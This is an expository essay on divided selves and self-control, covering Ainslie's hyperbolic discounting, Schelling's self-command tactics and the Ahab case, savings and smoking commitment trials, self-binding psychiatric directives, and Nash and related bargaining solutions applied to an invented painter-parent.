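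Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with students, half of whom smoked. They found the smallest sum that each student would take in one day over a fixed larger sum in ten days. They then told the students that they would offer this choice four to six times, two weeks apart, and ended up offering it four times. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series at once, and also when the experimenters suggested that their present choice predicted their later ones. Neither method made the non-smokers more patient. Ainslie thinks they may already have been controlling their impulses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

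Ainslie and Monterosso gave rats a choice between a smaller amount of sugar water sooner and a larger amount later, with the amounts set so that the rats were nearly indifferent. The rats chose the larger amount more often when the choices were bundled, so that one choice settled the next three trials, than when they chose trial by trial. Rats have no culture of thrift, so the experiment is good evidence that the effect of bundling comes from the way animals value delayed rewards. It doesn't show whether people use their choices as precedents, since rats presumably don't.

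There is also some evidence from relapse. In a 1977 experiment, researchers gave alcoholic volunteers either punch containing alcohol or a placebo that tasted the same. Volunteers who believed they had drunk alcohol felt a craving, but the alcohol itself did not produce one. Ainslie would expect this result if a lapse does its damage by changing what people believe about themselves. But believing they have had a drink might also make people want another even if they have made no resolution. Ainslie describes the controlled research as tenuous but promising, which seems fair.

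### What personal rules cost

The more that depends on a rule, the more powerful the rule becomes and the more damage a breach does. Someone who has staked her whole sobriety on never drinking may go from one drink to a binge, because the first drink has already destroyed what she was protecting. The damage can also spread to other parts of life. A recovering alcoholic who catches herself putting off an unrelated task may conclude that her will is weaker than she thought and become less confident about staying sober. She may then become more rigid to prove that she is strong, or give up.

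Allowing exceptions carries a different risk, because a person who accepts good excuses gets practice in inventing bad ones, but allowing none makes her inflexible. Scott-Kakures adds self-deception and a loss of appetite to the harms that Ainslie describes. Someone with much to lose by breaking a perfect record has a motive not to notice a lapse. Ainslie treats miserliness and overwork as temporary preferences, though they may last for years. On his view, a will can become so efficient at securing rewards that the person gets less satisfaction from them.

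Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, found no apparent disagreement among the 26 commentaries on his article that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. However, some commentators thought that other models would make the same predictions, for example by treating delay as a form of risk. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021) argues that Ainslie gives discounting too much weight. Animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing, and people have developed cultural methods for turning uncertainty into measurable risks. If that is right, some apparent conflicts between selves may be one person's reasonable doubt about whether the larger reward will come.

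Other commentators questioned how willpower works in practice. Ainslie had separated resolve, which relies on precedents, from suppression, which blocks out a temptation without reconsidering it. He held that suppression always takes effort but resolve need not. Massin and Gauchot (2021) reject the claim about resolve in *Resolve is always effortful*. Ainslie can point to Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining that day takes little effort. But their rule has the support of a religion and a community, which a private resolution to cut down usually lacks. The philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez argued that people also need the skill to notice when they need self-control, choose a suitable method and check whether it is working. *Willpower is overrated* cites some field studies in which people usually resisted temptation when they tried,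 and others in which they succeeded less than half the time.

### A bargain or a forecast?

Responding to an earlier version of Ainslie's theory, the philosopher Michael Bratman objected that the selves are not in a true prisoner's dilemma. Today's self will be gone by tomorrow, so tomorrow's self can't reward it for waiting or punish it for giving in, and has no motive to try. Ainslie answers that retaliation isn't necessary. He thinks a past lapse has the same effect, because it is realistic evidence that later selves won't cooperate and so gives the present self less reason to cooperate.

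The answer seems good enough as an account of what people do. In the four-choice example, the present self loses 11 if the others give in, whether from spite or from discouragement. Scott-Kakures is more concerned with whether the person has a reason to act. Suppose a man refused a drink yesterday and wants one today. He might think that because he refused in the same position yesterday, he will probably refuse again. But he still has to decide, and although yesterday's refusal is evidence about what he will do, it isn't obvious why it should also be a reason to do it.

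Ainslie's best reply is that the reason lies in the future, because today's refusal will be part of the record the man consults tomorrow and will help keep up his confidence. This reasoning is still circular, since the record will influence him tomorrow only if he still treats it as a guide, but it needn't be irrational. People accept banknotes because they expect others to accept them, and this works well enough. However, if the man realised that he could simply stop counting his lapses as evidence, he would have a good excuse to drink.

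Even if the reply succeeds, "bargain" is a loose word here. In an ordinary bargain, each side gives something up in return for something from the other. Today's self gives up a small reward but receives nothing from tomorrow's self. Its sacrifice improves the prospects of later selves, whose rewards it values at a discount.

### If the selves could meet

We can still ask what the selves would agree to if they could meet and bind themselves to a deal. Suppose a person has 120 to spend over three periods. As in the earlier example of the planner and doers, his satisfaction in each period equals the square root of what he spends, but this time there is no planner. Each self counts its own satisfaction in full, all later satisfaction at half, and earlier satisfaction not at all. This is a simple case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

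Without an agreement, Self 1 spends 83, and Self 2 then spends 30 and leaves 7 for Self 3. Self 1 would like the other two to have equal amounts, but it has less reason to save because it knows Self 2 won't share equally. Self 1 and Self 2 could both do better if Self 1 left more money and Self 2 passed more of it on. If the disagreement point is the outcome without an agreement, the Nash solution to their bargaining is for the three selves to spend 68, 29 and 23. Self 3 takes no part in the negotiations but gets about three times as much as it would without an agreement.

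In the second period, after Self 1 has spent its 68, Self 2 has 52 left and would now rather spend 42 and leave 10. If Self 1 foresees this, it will go back to spending 83. The agreement therefore needs a commitment device, such as an account that limits what Self 2 can withdraw. Recursive self-prediction can't replace the device here, because Self 3 will spend whatever is left, so Self 2 puts no later cooperation at risk by breaking the agreement. Ainslie's truces need an open-ended series of choices, or at least a long one.

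The two approaches also differ in what they can predict. The formal bargain gives one answer once we know the preferences and the disagreement point. Ainslie denies that anyone could work out a person's choices from incentives alone, because those choices also depend on how the person interprets their own record. He thinks economists have avoided recursive self-prediction for that reason, with the partial exception of Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In 2004 they kept most of Ainslie's account of personal rules but based it on quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

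### Stable truces and fair ones

A truce is stable when none of the selves has a reason to break it, given what it expects the others to do. In the four-choice example, a person who believes that waiting now will make him wait later can keep choosing the large rewards indefinitely. But if he expects to give in later whatever he does now, he compares 50 with 40 and takes the small reward, which confirms his expectation. Both patterns are stable and his preferences are the same in each, so which one he settles into may depend on whether he had a bad week when he first tried to wait.

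A truce can last without being fair, because it can last without any reason for dividing the benefits one way rather than another. The smokers who abstain on the Sabbath give one day to the self who wants clean lungs and six to the self who wants tobacco. This arrangement lasts because the Sabbath is a clear line, and a line in the middle of Wednesday afternoon would be much harder to keep. Nobody chose the ratio by asking what each self could reasonably claim. The formal bargain between the three spenders has a similar weakness. Self 1 keeps 68 of the 120 largely because it would have taken 83 without an agreement, and it could have taken 83 only because it came first.

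People may also keep a truce they would reject if they thought about it. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She could treat this as a minor failure, but she may fear that another attempt would damage her confidence in other situations too, and so decide that she can't talk in class. She protects her confidence elsewhere by giving up on one place where she needs it. She may keep to this decision for years and still wish she had spoken up.

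## Self-command and the problem of taking sides

Ainslie's successive selves can sometimes reach a truce, because each has a reason to protect the next one's confidence. Schelling was more interested in people whose selves reach no truce, and in what a friend, a surgeon or a court should do when such a person asks for opposite things at different times.

Shefrin and Thaler would have a planner settle the conflict. Schelling thinks a person in real conflict has no such referee, which he calls a superself, and no agreed way to weigh what the two selves want. He therefore treats the selves as players in a strategic game. A committee can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Schelling expects a divided person's choices to be inconsistent in similar ways. He also expects waste. For example, someone may keep no telephone or car keys in the house because one self would misuse them, even though both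 selves have legitimate uses for them.

Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, observes that the "straight" self may be in command most of the time, but the wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plans. For example, a man who stays sober from Monday to Friday can still lose his job over what he does when drunk on Saturday night.

### Tactics against a later self

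The most reliable tactic is to remove an option altogether. Schelling heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and served people only what they had ordered then. Some dieters have had their jaws wired shut. Keeping no alcohol in the house is a weaker version, since it works only until the drinker goes out to buy some.

Other tactics leave the option open but delay it. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, Schelling (1984) recommends delays because the crisis may pass before the time is up. He had earlier imagined a device that causes pain whenever it detects nicotine in a smoker's blood, and that the smoker can switch off only at three hours' notice. If the smoker's resolve returns in that time, he cancels the notice. Some people manage this without a device by allowing themselves a cigarette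 whenever they like, provided they wait first. They rarely give notice, and when they do, they almost always withdraw it. Schelling couldn't explain why this works, since a smoker who knew he would change his mind might refuse to wait.

People also set up penalties for giving in, by betting that they won't or by telling the whole family that they have quit. They may then give in anyway and suffer the penalty too. In a stranger version, a man lets himself sleep late only if he then skips the baseball on television. Schelling tried this and found that it could work, although it requires someone who lacked the willpower to get out of bed to have enough of it later that day to leave the television off.

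Another tactic is to avoid whatever sets off the craving. People who are giving up cigarettes sometimes give up alcohol at first, because a few glasses of wine make it easier to excuse a cigarette after dinner. A person can also enlist others, such as a friend who counts his calories or a group like Alcoholics Anonymous. Deceit is useful against other people but hard to use on oneself. A smoker can throw a key into the dark where he won't find it until morning, but he can't hide his cigarettes and forget where he put them.

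### Trials with savers and smokers

Economists have tested commitment devices in randomised trials, several of them in the Philippines. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its main attraction. Of those offered the account, 202 people (28 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, an amount equal to 81 per cent of clients' average savings before the trial.

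Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. The difference among men was similar but not statistically significant. This suggests that some clients knew they were inconsistent and wanted protection from it. But the account didn't require further deposits, so a client who had chosen a date could stop paying in without breaking any commitment.

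The economist Anett John tested a stricter account in an experiment with 913 people on low incomes. Clients promised to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports take-up of 27 per cent, against 42 per cent for an account that only restricted withdrawals. The instalment account greatly increased average savings, but 55 per cent of its clients defaulted and lost money. John thinks they may have set their penalties too low. People who seemed to understand their self-control problems well were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, so the account may have attracted people who knew they needed a penalty but underestimated how large.

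Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a contract that put their own money at risk. A smoker who signed paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, the bank returned the money, and if he failed, it gave everything to charity. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11 per cent signed, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. At six months, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. In a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake, the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7 points. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group had quit by then, depending on how one counts the people who missed the test.

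This is a good result for a method of quitting smoking, but only 34 per cent of those who signed passed the six-month test. The twelve-month estimate may also be too high. If the offer did nothing for the smokers who declined it, even 3.4 points would mean about 31 extra quitters for every hundred who signed. That is nearly as many as the 34 who passed at six months, some of whom would presumably have quit anyway. Both figures could be right if some people failed the first test and quit later, or if the offer encouraged smokers who didn't sign. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

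It is also unclear whether the money caused the effect. Most clients could have a bank employee visit every week to collect their deposits, and J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial, notes that these visits may account for some of the effect. Over 99 per cent of another group accepted wallet-sized pictures of diseased lungs and similar warnings, but the pictures had no effect on quitting.

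If a smoker forfeits his deposit and smokes as much as before, both of his selves are worse off than they would have been without the contract. Giné and colleagues point out that those who failed had usually deposited less, and that several said they had cut down, so the loss may be smaller than the failure rate suggests.

### Ahab and the hot iron

Anyone who agrees to hold a friend's cigarettes may later have to decide which of the friend's selves to obey. Schelling's main example comes from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Ahab begs him not to, but three seamen hold him down while the blacksmith does it. When the story resumes, Ahab shows no sign of a grudge.

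At first Schelling thought this was an easy case. Anyone who loved Ahab, or any conscientious stranger, should have held him down. In Ahab's place, Schelling would have thanked them afterwards. People usually justify overruling someone who is drunk or half asleep by saying he isn't quite himself. The sailors couldn't say that of Ahab, because until the iron touched him he understood the stakes better than they did.

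Schelling then wonders whether his thanks would prove that the sailors had done right. If they had hurt one man to save another, the second man's gratitude would not prove it. The Ahab who recovers is much like that second man, because by then the pain is over. Schelling imagines that his own leg has been burned, that he has thanked everyone, and that he then learns the other leg needs the same treatment. He might want to withdraw his thanks in case people took them for consent.

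Schelling also notes that it is easy for him to be brave on Ahab's behalf because he is not about to be burned himself. If he were, he would plead as Ahab did, and nobody would trust his judgement then either. The same bias affects everyday cases. Schelling believes that a person setting an alarm clock fully appreciates how unpleasant getting up will be, but he admits that he writes only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no say.

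An earlier thought experiment of Schelling's does not avoid this difficulty, though it may seem to. A victim must suffer severe pain for 30 minutes, but after the first five he can stop it by hitting a button. If he does, the ordeal starts again the next day, and so on until he endures the full half hour. Schelling thinks many people would hit the button every time, but he expects that he himself would disconnect it during the pain if he could. The self in pain would then have chosen to endure it. But Schelling is not in pain when he predicts this. A man who had already had one leg cauterised and asked for the same treatment on the other would be a better witness, though even he would be relying on memory, and Schelling thinks people remember pain badly.

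Schelling tentatively concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. Many economists hold that there is no way to test whether one person gets more satisfaction from a meal than another does. Schelling thinks it is no easier to compare the Ahab who suffers with the Ahab who survives. Yet people choose whom to benefit all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who loves music most. He infers that they don't base these choices on comparisons of utility. In Ahab's case, he finds he is simply on the side of the Ahab who wants to live. When he tries to weigh the pain against the life, he begins to give in to the pain, so he stops trying.

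This is a candid description of how onlookers behave, but it doesn't show that they have no better basis for deciding. The person with the spare ticket seems to be making a rough comparison, and would choose differently after learning that the music lover had gone deaf. Schelling asks whether the decision would be easier if Ahab were old and had only a few years to gain. If that matters at all, the onlooker is weighing something, however badly, as well as taking sides.

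### The self that plans ahead

An onlooker who can't compare the selves might still be able to tell which of them is the real person. In a footnote, Schelling reports a test proposed by the philosopher Jon Elster. Typically, one self plans ahead and makes arrangements to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster suggests treating the self that plans as the authentic one.

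For the smoker, this gives the verdict most people would expect, since one self throws away the cigarettes and the other only wants one now. It does not help with Ahab, because the sailors made all the arrangements, rather than the man who begs or the man who recovers.

Anorexia is a harder test. Schelling mentions girls whose fear of fat has become a phobia, and who learned to control what they ate by vomiting and now cannot stop. Suppose such a girl's fear does all her planning, while her hunger takes over only at an occasional meal. By Elster's criterion the fear is the authentic self and her mother ought to help her resist food, which hardly anyone would accept. Elster could reply that once she is unable to stop, she is no longer planning, but that would change the verdict only after the illness had taken hold. While she was still in control, his criterion would have supported the fear.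 According to a review of Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984), dieting can shade into anorexia, and it may be impossible to say on which day a friend should change sides.

The girl might also, when she is calmer, ask her mother to sit with her at meals. Then the self that wants to recover is planning too, so planning no longer distinguishes the two selves. Planning is evidence of organisation and foresight, which a harmful self can have as well as a good one. Schelling observed that the supposedly weak "flesh" is often as ingenious as the spirit at getting round its opponent's tricks.

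Schelling doubts that there is always one authentic self to find. He describes a patient who pleads at night to die, is relieved at midday that nobody took the plea seriously, and pleads again the next night. Gloom may make the night self exaggerate, or the day self may have forgotten how bad the nights are. But perhaps both are authentic, like conjoined twins who live or die together but don't share pain. In that case, Schelling says, the issue is "distributive, not one of identification". The onlooker has to deal fairly with two selves with opposed needs, and finding out which of them plans ahead would not be enough.

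### Promises, vows and psychiatric directives

American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, was reluctant to recognise different selves. A man could pay a residential slimming camp to keep him until he had lost weight, but the camp had to let him go when he asked. If it released him early, he could withhold the fee but couldn't sue. Yet the courts would hold him to a loan agreement that he regretted the next morning.

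A legal promise needs someone to receive it. A borrower who can bind himself to repay can get a loan that nobody would otherwise give him. Whoever receives a promise can also release the person who made it. A man who promises himself never to smoke can therefore release himself, and he will do so as soon as he wants a cigarette. A court won't enforce such a promise, though a church may support it. Schelling calls it a "vow", a term he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried.

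Enforcing a vow would be awkward in any case. A lender notices when the money doesn't arrive and takes the borrower to court. But if a man skips the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast, nobody else has lost anything, so the state would have to reward informers. Schelling thought this too much like criminal law. The smoking contract in the Philippines avoided the problem by turning a vow into an agreement with a bank, which already held the money.

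Schelling saw a gap in the law here but wanted to explore it slowly, because the wrong self might go to court first. A man who has bound himself never to smoke might also learn that he is dying and may as well enjoy a cigarette. Some emergencies can be listed in advance. In the savings trial, Ashraf and colleagues report, clients could withdraw early with a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof that they were moving away. Schelling worried most about pressure from other people, since employers, judges and spouses can demand binding vows once they exist. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised.

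Psychiatry has gone further than most fields towards making a kind of vow enforceable. In *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) define a self-binding directive as a document in which a person consents in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis. He writes it while he is well, usually because he has learned from earlier episodes that he refuses treatment until it is too late. In it, he instructs his doctors to overrule him if he falls ill again and refuses.

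Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 and was changed in 2020, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that some other jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for them. England and Wales have a more general law on advance decisions, which few people with bipolar disorder seem to use. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys in which about 11 and 17 per cent had made a formal statement requesting treatment, and about 10 and 6 per cent a formal decision refusing it.

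Gergel and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of a British bipolar charity. Of 932 respondents with the diagnosis, 77 per cent thought it a good idea for an advance care plan to be binding even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. The researchers could analyse the reasons given by 565 people. Among the 463 who were in favour, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions, and some said that they become a different person. More than a third of them had been detained in hospital at least once.

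Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two-fifths said their thinking when ill could still be valid, and the same share saw a threat to their rights or dignity. One person enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and did far more damage when depressed. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive that covered both moods.

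Support among the respondents was strong, but fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey. Respondents read at the start of the question that some people thought such statements a good idea, and the question was about care plans in general, which need not involve compulsory treatment. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the self whom a directive would overrule was as poorly represented as Schelling's self who wants to stay in bed.

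Directives also settle the conflict in a way that Schelling could not use for Ahab. Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would apply a directive only when the person had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. On that view, only one of the two selves is competent, so doctors don't have to choose between competent selves. The difficult cases come early in an episode, when treatment might do the most good but the person can still reason. Some theorists would enforce a directive even then, which would mean siding openly with the earlier self. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects this approach and wants to abolish both involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity, though it supports people's right to plan ahead.

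### Negotiating without a mediator

A directive lets one self give orders to another, but a bargain would need the consent of both. Like the smoker's two selves, they never meet and have no mediator. Schelling suggests a way round this in the footnote that discusses Elster. Each self, while in command, could appoint an attorney with the power to reach and enforce a bargain, and the two attorneys could meet.

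For a smoker, they might agree to allow cigarettes only on Saturdays. The self who cares about health would stop destroying the Saturday supply, and the self who smokes would stop buying more during the week. Schelling concedes that the arrangement has no legal standing and might be impossible to enforce. Each self, when in command, could also dismiss the other's attorney. Preventing that would require an appointment the person could not revoke, which is close to the vow that courts refuse to enforce.

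The scheme also requires two selves that both think ahead, since one that lives only for the present episode would never hire an attorney. Schelling suspects that such pairs are rare. A bargain would be most useful to them, because Elster's criterion fails when both selves plan.

*Intrapersonal negotiation*, a first-person post on the forum Less Wrong, describes an attempt to bargain without attorneys. Its author has bipolar II disorder and identifies three sub-agents: one neutral, one hypomanic (energetic, productive and reckless), and one depressed and at times suicidal. The author regards them as a useful model, not as three actual people. In the neutral state, the author worked out a compromise in which the depressed self would not attempt suicide and the neutral self would give the hypomanic one more freedom, including for physically risky exercise. This compromise was possible only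 because the depressed and neutral selves judged the danger differently. The depressed self hoped that the added freedom might lead to a fatal accident, while the neutral self thought an accident very unlikely.

The author remembered the terms in every mood, which did part of the attorneys' job here. All three selves also cared about the same family and friends. But the mediator was also one of the parties. The author wrote the account in the neutral state and admits to preferring the current mood's viewpoint. Most of the enforcement came from other people, who had agreed to watch for hypomania and rein it in.

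The author doubted that the depressed self was sincere, but thought the agreement gave it one more reason to hold back, and felt it had helped twice. The agreement had been in place for less than a year, and the author gave far more credit to preventing depression and treating it early. One reader feared that the bargain would make the worst of both moods more effective, and another that it gave the depressed self more power than necessary. Both objections seem right, since the hypomanic self gained its extra freedom only because the depressed one was dangerous. When readers urged the author to show the agreement to a psychiatrist, the author promised to bring it up.

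## Which division would be fair: four bargaining solutions applied to one person

Even if the parts of a person could meet and wanted a fair division, they would need a rule for finding one. Economists have proposed several, and an invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Nora wants to be both a wholly devoted painter and a wholly present parent. She has 20 free hours a week and spends a share x of them painting and the rest with her children. The painter's utility is x, so each hour of painting adds the same amount. The parent's utility is √(1 − x), so the first hours with the children add the most. A quarter of Nora's free time gives the parent half of its maximum utility.

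The disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst outcome for each part. The painter gets 0 if Nora never paints, and the parent gets 0 if she is never with the children. This point is a baseline for measuring gains, not a forecast of what would happen if the parts failed to agree, and other baselines would change some of the answers. Nora resembles Kay, who was torn between the beach and the painting course. The numbers describe what each part wants, but not how a unit of the painter's utility compares with a unit of the parent's.

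### Four rules and their answers

The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, here x√(1 − x). The product is largest where its square, x²(1 − x), is largest, and the slope of the square, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3. Nora should therefore paint for two-thirds of her time, or just over 13 hours a week. The painter's gain is then 0.67 and the parent's is 0.58. From there, a small shift of time that raised one part's gain by 1 per cent would lower the other's by about 1 per cent.

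In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) began with conditions that a solution ought to meet, which economists call axioms, and showed that only the product rule meets them all. Efficiency requires that the parties not settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. Symmetry requires equal utilities when the parties are in identical positions. The answer must also stay the same if we rescale either party's utility. Finally, if the parties would choose an outcome from a list, they should still choose it after other outcomes are removed.

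To follow Nash's proof with Nora's numbers, we multiply the painter's utility by 1.5 and the parent's by 1.73, so that both equal 1 when x is 2/3. On these scales, no division of Nora's time gives the two parts a total of more than 2. An imaginary, luckier Nora could have any pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less. Her parts are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1. The real Nora has fewer options, but that outcome is still one of them, so it is her answer too. The argument is valid, but it relies on a life that nobody could lead, in which the painter could get a third more satisfaction than the real Nora would get from painting all the time.

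Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same numbers for an imagined tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. In one version, the Union's utility falls in a straight line as the tariff rises, and the country's rises with its square root. The Nash solution gives the Union two-thirds of the most it could get, as it does the painter. Kıbrıs notes that all the standard rules treat two disputes alike if their utilities and disagreement points match, and that critics object to this. Nora's case partly supports the critics, because her children have an interest in how she spends her time, and that interest affects the result only as far as the parent in her takes account of it.

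In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. The painter and the parent could each get 1 at best, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.62. Each part gets about 62 per cent of what it would have if Nora lived for it alone. In a 20-hour week, she paints for about an hour less than under the Nash solution.

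This rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and indifference to scale but replaces the condition about shorter lists with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, if new options increase the most that one part can get for any given amount the other gets, and leave the other's best outcome unchanged, the first part should not end up with less. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, notes that adding either monotonicity or the condition about shorter lists to the three shared conditions leaves only one solution in each case.

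The Nash solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose Nora could paint full time, parent full time, rent a studio near the school that would give each part 0.75 out of 1, or mix these. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose the studio. Then a room at home becomes free. Painting there full time would satisfy the painter completely and give the parent 0.7, because the children could wander in. The Nash solution is now to paint at home full time, so the parent drops from 0.75 to 0.7 although its prospects have improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Nora would paint at home on ten days out of thirteen and spend the others wholly with the children, which gives each part 0.77.

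The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, as large as possible. For Nora this means x = √(1 − x), so x is 0.62. This is the same result as before only because each part's best possible gain happens to be 1. The rule ignores unchosen options and satisfies monotonicity, so it avoids the trouble with the room at home, but it is not indifferent to scale. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proved that bargainers who follow a plausible set of axioms of this kind must compare their utilities with each other.

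The utilitarian solution maximises the sum, x + √(1 − x). As x rises, the painter gains at a steady rate of 1 and the parent loses at a rate of 1/(2√(1 − x)). The two rates are equal when √(1 − x) is 0.5, which makes x 0.75. Nora then paints for 15 hours a week, and the painter gets 0.75 and the parent 0.5. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed that an efficient rule must be utilitarian if it also meets a condition called linearity. Roughly, linearity means that when chance will decide which of two problems the parties face, it should make no difference whether they settle before or after they find out.

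### Changing the painter's scale

Nobody measured the painter's utility. We could have written it as 2x or x/2 without changing the painter's preferences, including those between gambles. The table gives the share of time that Nora would spend painting under each rule.

| Rule | Painter's utility x | Painter's utility 2x | Painter's utility x/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
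| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0 |

Doubling the painter's utility doubles every product in the Nash calculation, so the same division still gives the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky calculation, it doubles both the painter's gain and the painter's best possible gain, so the fraction stays the same. The egalitarian rule now requires 2x = √(1 − x), and x falls to 0.39. The painter needs less time to reach any given level of utility, so the parent gets more. Under the utilitarian rule, an hour of painting counts for twice as much, and x rises to 0.94.

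Even equality is ambiguous, since it can mean equal gains or equal losses. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) also considers an equal-loss rule, under which both parties fall short of their best outcomes by the same amount. On the original scale, both rules give 0.62. When we double the painter's scale, the equal-gain rule gives 0.39 and the equal-loss rule gives 0.75.

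Indifference to scale avoids arbitrary numbers, and Rachmilevitch suggests it can also be read as a principle of justice. If two people share a pie, the size of one person's slice should not depend on how intensely the other wants pie. In Nora's case, this principle protects her parent side from losing out if her painter side learns to want everything more intensely.

But a change of scale can also represent a real change in Nora's life. Suppose she injures her hand and the painter gets half as much from every hour. Her situation now matches the last column of the table. Under the utilitarian rule she should stop painting, and under the egalitarian rule she should paint for 0.83 of her time to make up for the injury. Both results seem extreme, but they at least reflect the injury. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules leave her week unchanged because they treat the injury like a change of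 units.

This is a drawback if Nora can plan ahead. Suppose the injury has a 50% chance of happening next year. If she waits to find out and then applies the Nash rule, she paints for 0.67 of her time whether or not she is injured. The painter's expected utility is 0.5 and the parent's is 0.58. If she applies the rule now, to the year as a whole, she will paint for 0.83 of her time if she is healthy and 0.33 if she is injured. The painter's expected utility is still 0.5, but the parent's rises to 0.61, so waiting makes the parent worse off without helping the painter. Under the utilitarian rule, she paints for 0.75 of her time if she is healthy and not at all if she is injured, whether she decides now or waits, as Myerson's theorem requires.

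A defender of the Nash rule can reasonably answer that Nora should apply it once, to her whole life, rather than to each year separately. The painter's satisfaction in a healthy year can be compared with its satisfaction in an injured year, because the same part has both. It remains unclear whether the painter's satisfaction can be compared with the parent's.

### Can one person compare the two?

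Schelling found Ahab's pain and Ahab's life as hard to compare as the satisfactions of two people. If the same is true of Nora's two ideals, she can't use the egalitarian or the utilitarian rule, because both need a common scale.

One reply is that Nora has felt both sides. Nobody can feel another person's pleasure, but Nora remembers both a good day in the studio and a good day at the beach with her children. The reply is stronger for Nora than it would be for Ahab, since she can calmly consider both ideals at once.

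Still, she has felt less than the reply assumes. She has only painted and parented part-time, so she does not know what complete devotion to either would be like. Her mood will also affect the comparison, so the studio may look better after a row with her son than it did that morning. And utility in these models measures what a part prefers, which may not be what feels good. The painter in her might prefer a miserable year that produced one fine picture to a pleasant year that produced none, in which case comparing how pleasant her studio days and beach days are would measure the wrong thing.

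Nora might look at her past choices instead. If she once missed the opening of her own exhibition to see a school play, she seems to have ranked the play higher, but the part of her that wanted to see it may only have been stronger that evening. If we used her past choices to set the scale, the part that had usually won would seem to have the better claim.

If Nora can compare the two perfectly, there is a further difficulty. If she knew exactly how much each hour was worth to each part, and thought only the total mattered, she could add up the values and act on the result. She would have a single ranking of her possible lives, like the ordinary consumer of economic theory, and the parts would have nothing to negotiate. She might instead want to spread the gains evenly, but then she would be acting as a judge between the parts.

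Most people are probably somewhere in between. Nora might be sure that a life of painting is worth between half and twice as much to the painter as a life with the children is to the parent. Even this comparison is more than Schelling would allow, but it hardly narrows the answer. Over that range, the egalitarian rule gives anything from 0.39 to 0.83, and the utilitarian rule gives anything from 0 to 0.94.

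If a correct common scale exists but Nora doesn't know what it is, she can use the Nash solution as a hedge. Rachmilevitch reports that, for two parties, it is the only rule that ignores changes of scale, never gives a party less than the worse of its egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes, and never jumps to a different answer when the problem changes slightly. On Nora's original scale, for example, the painter gets 0.67 under Nash, compared with 0.62 under the egalitarian rule and 0.75 under the utilitarian rule. The parent gets 0.58, compared with 0.62 and 0.5 respectively. This guaranteed minimum holds on every scale, including the correct one. For people with three or more parts, no rule that ignores scale can guarantee it.

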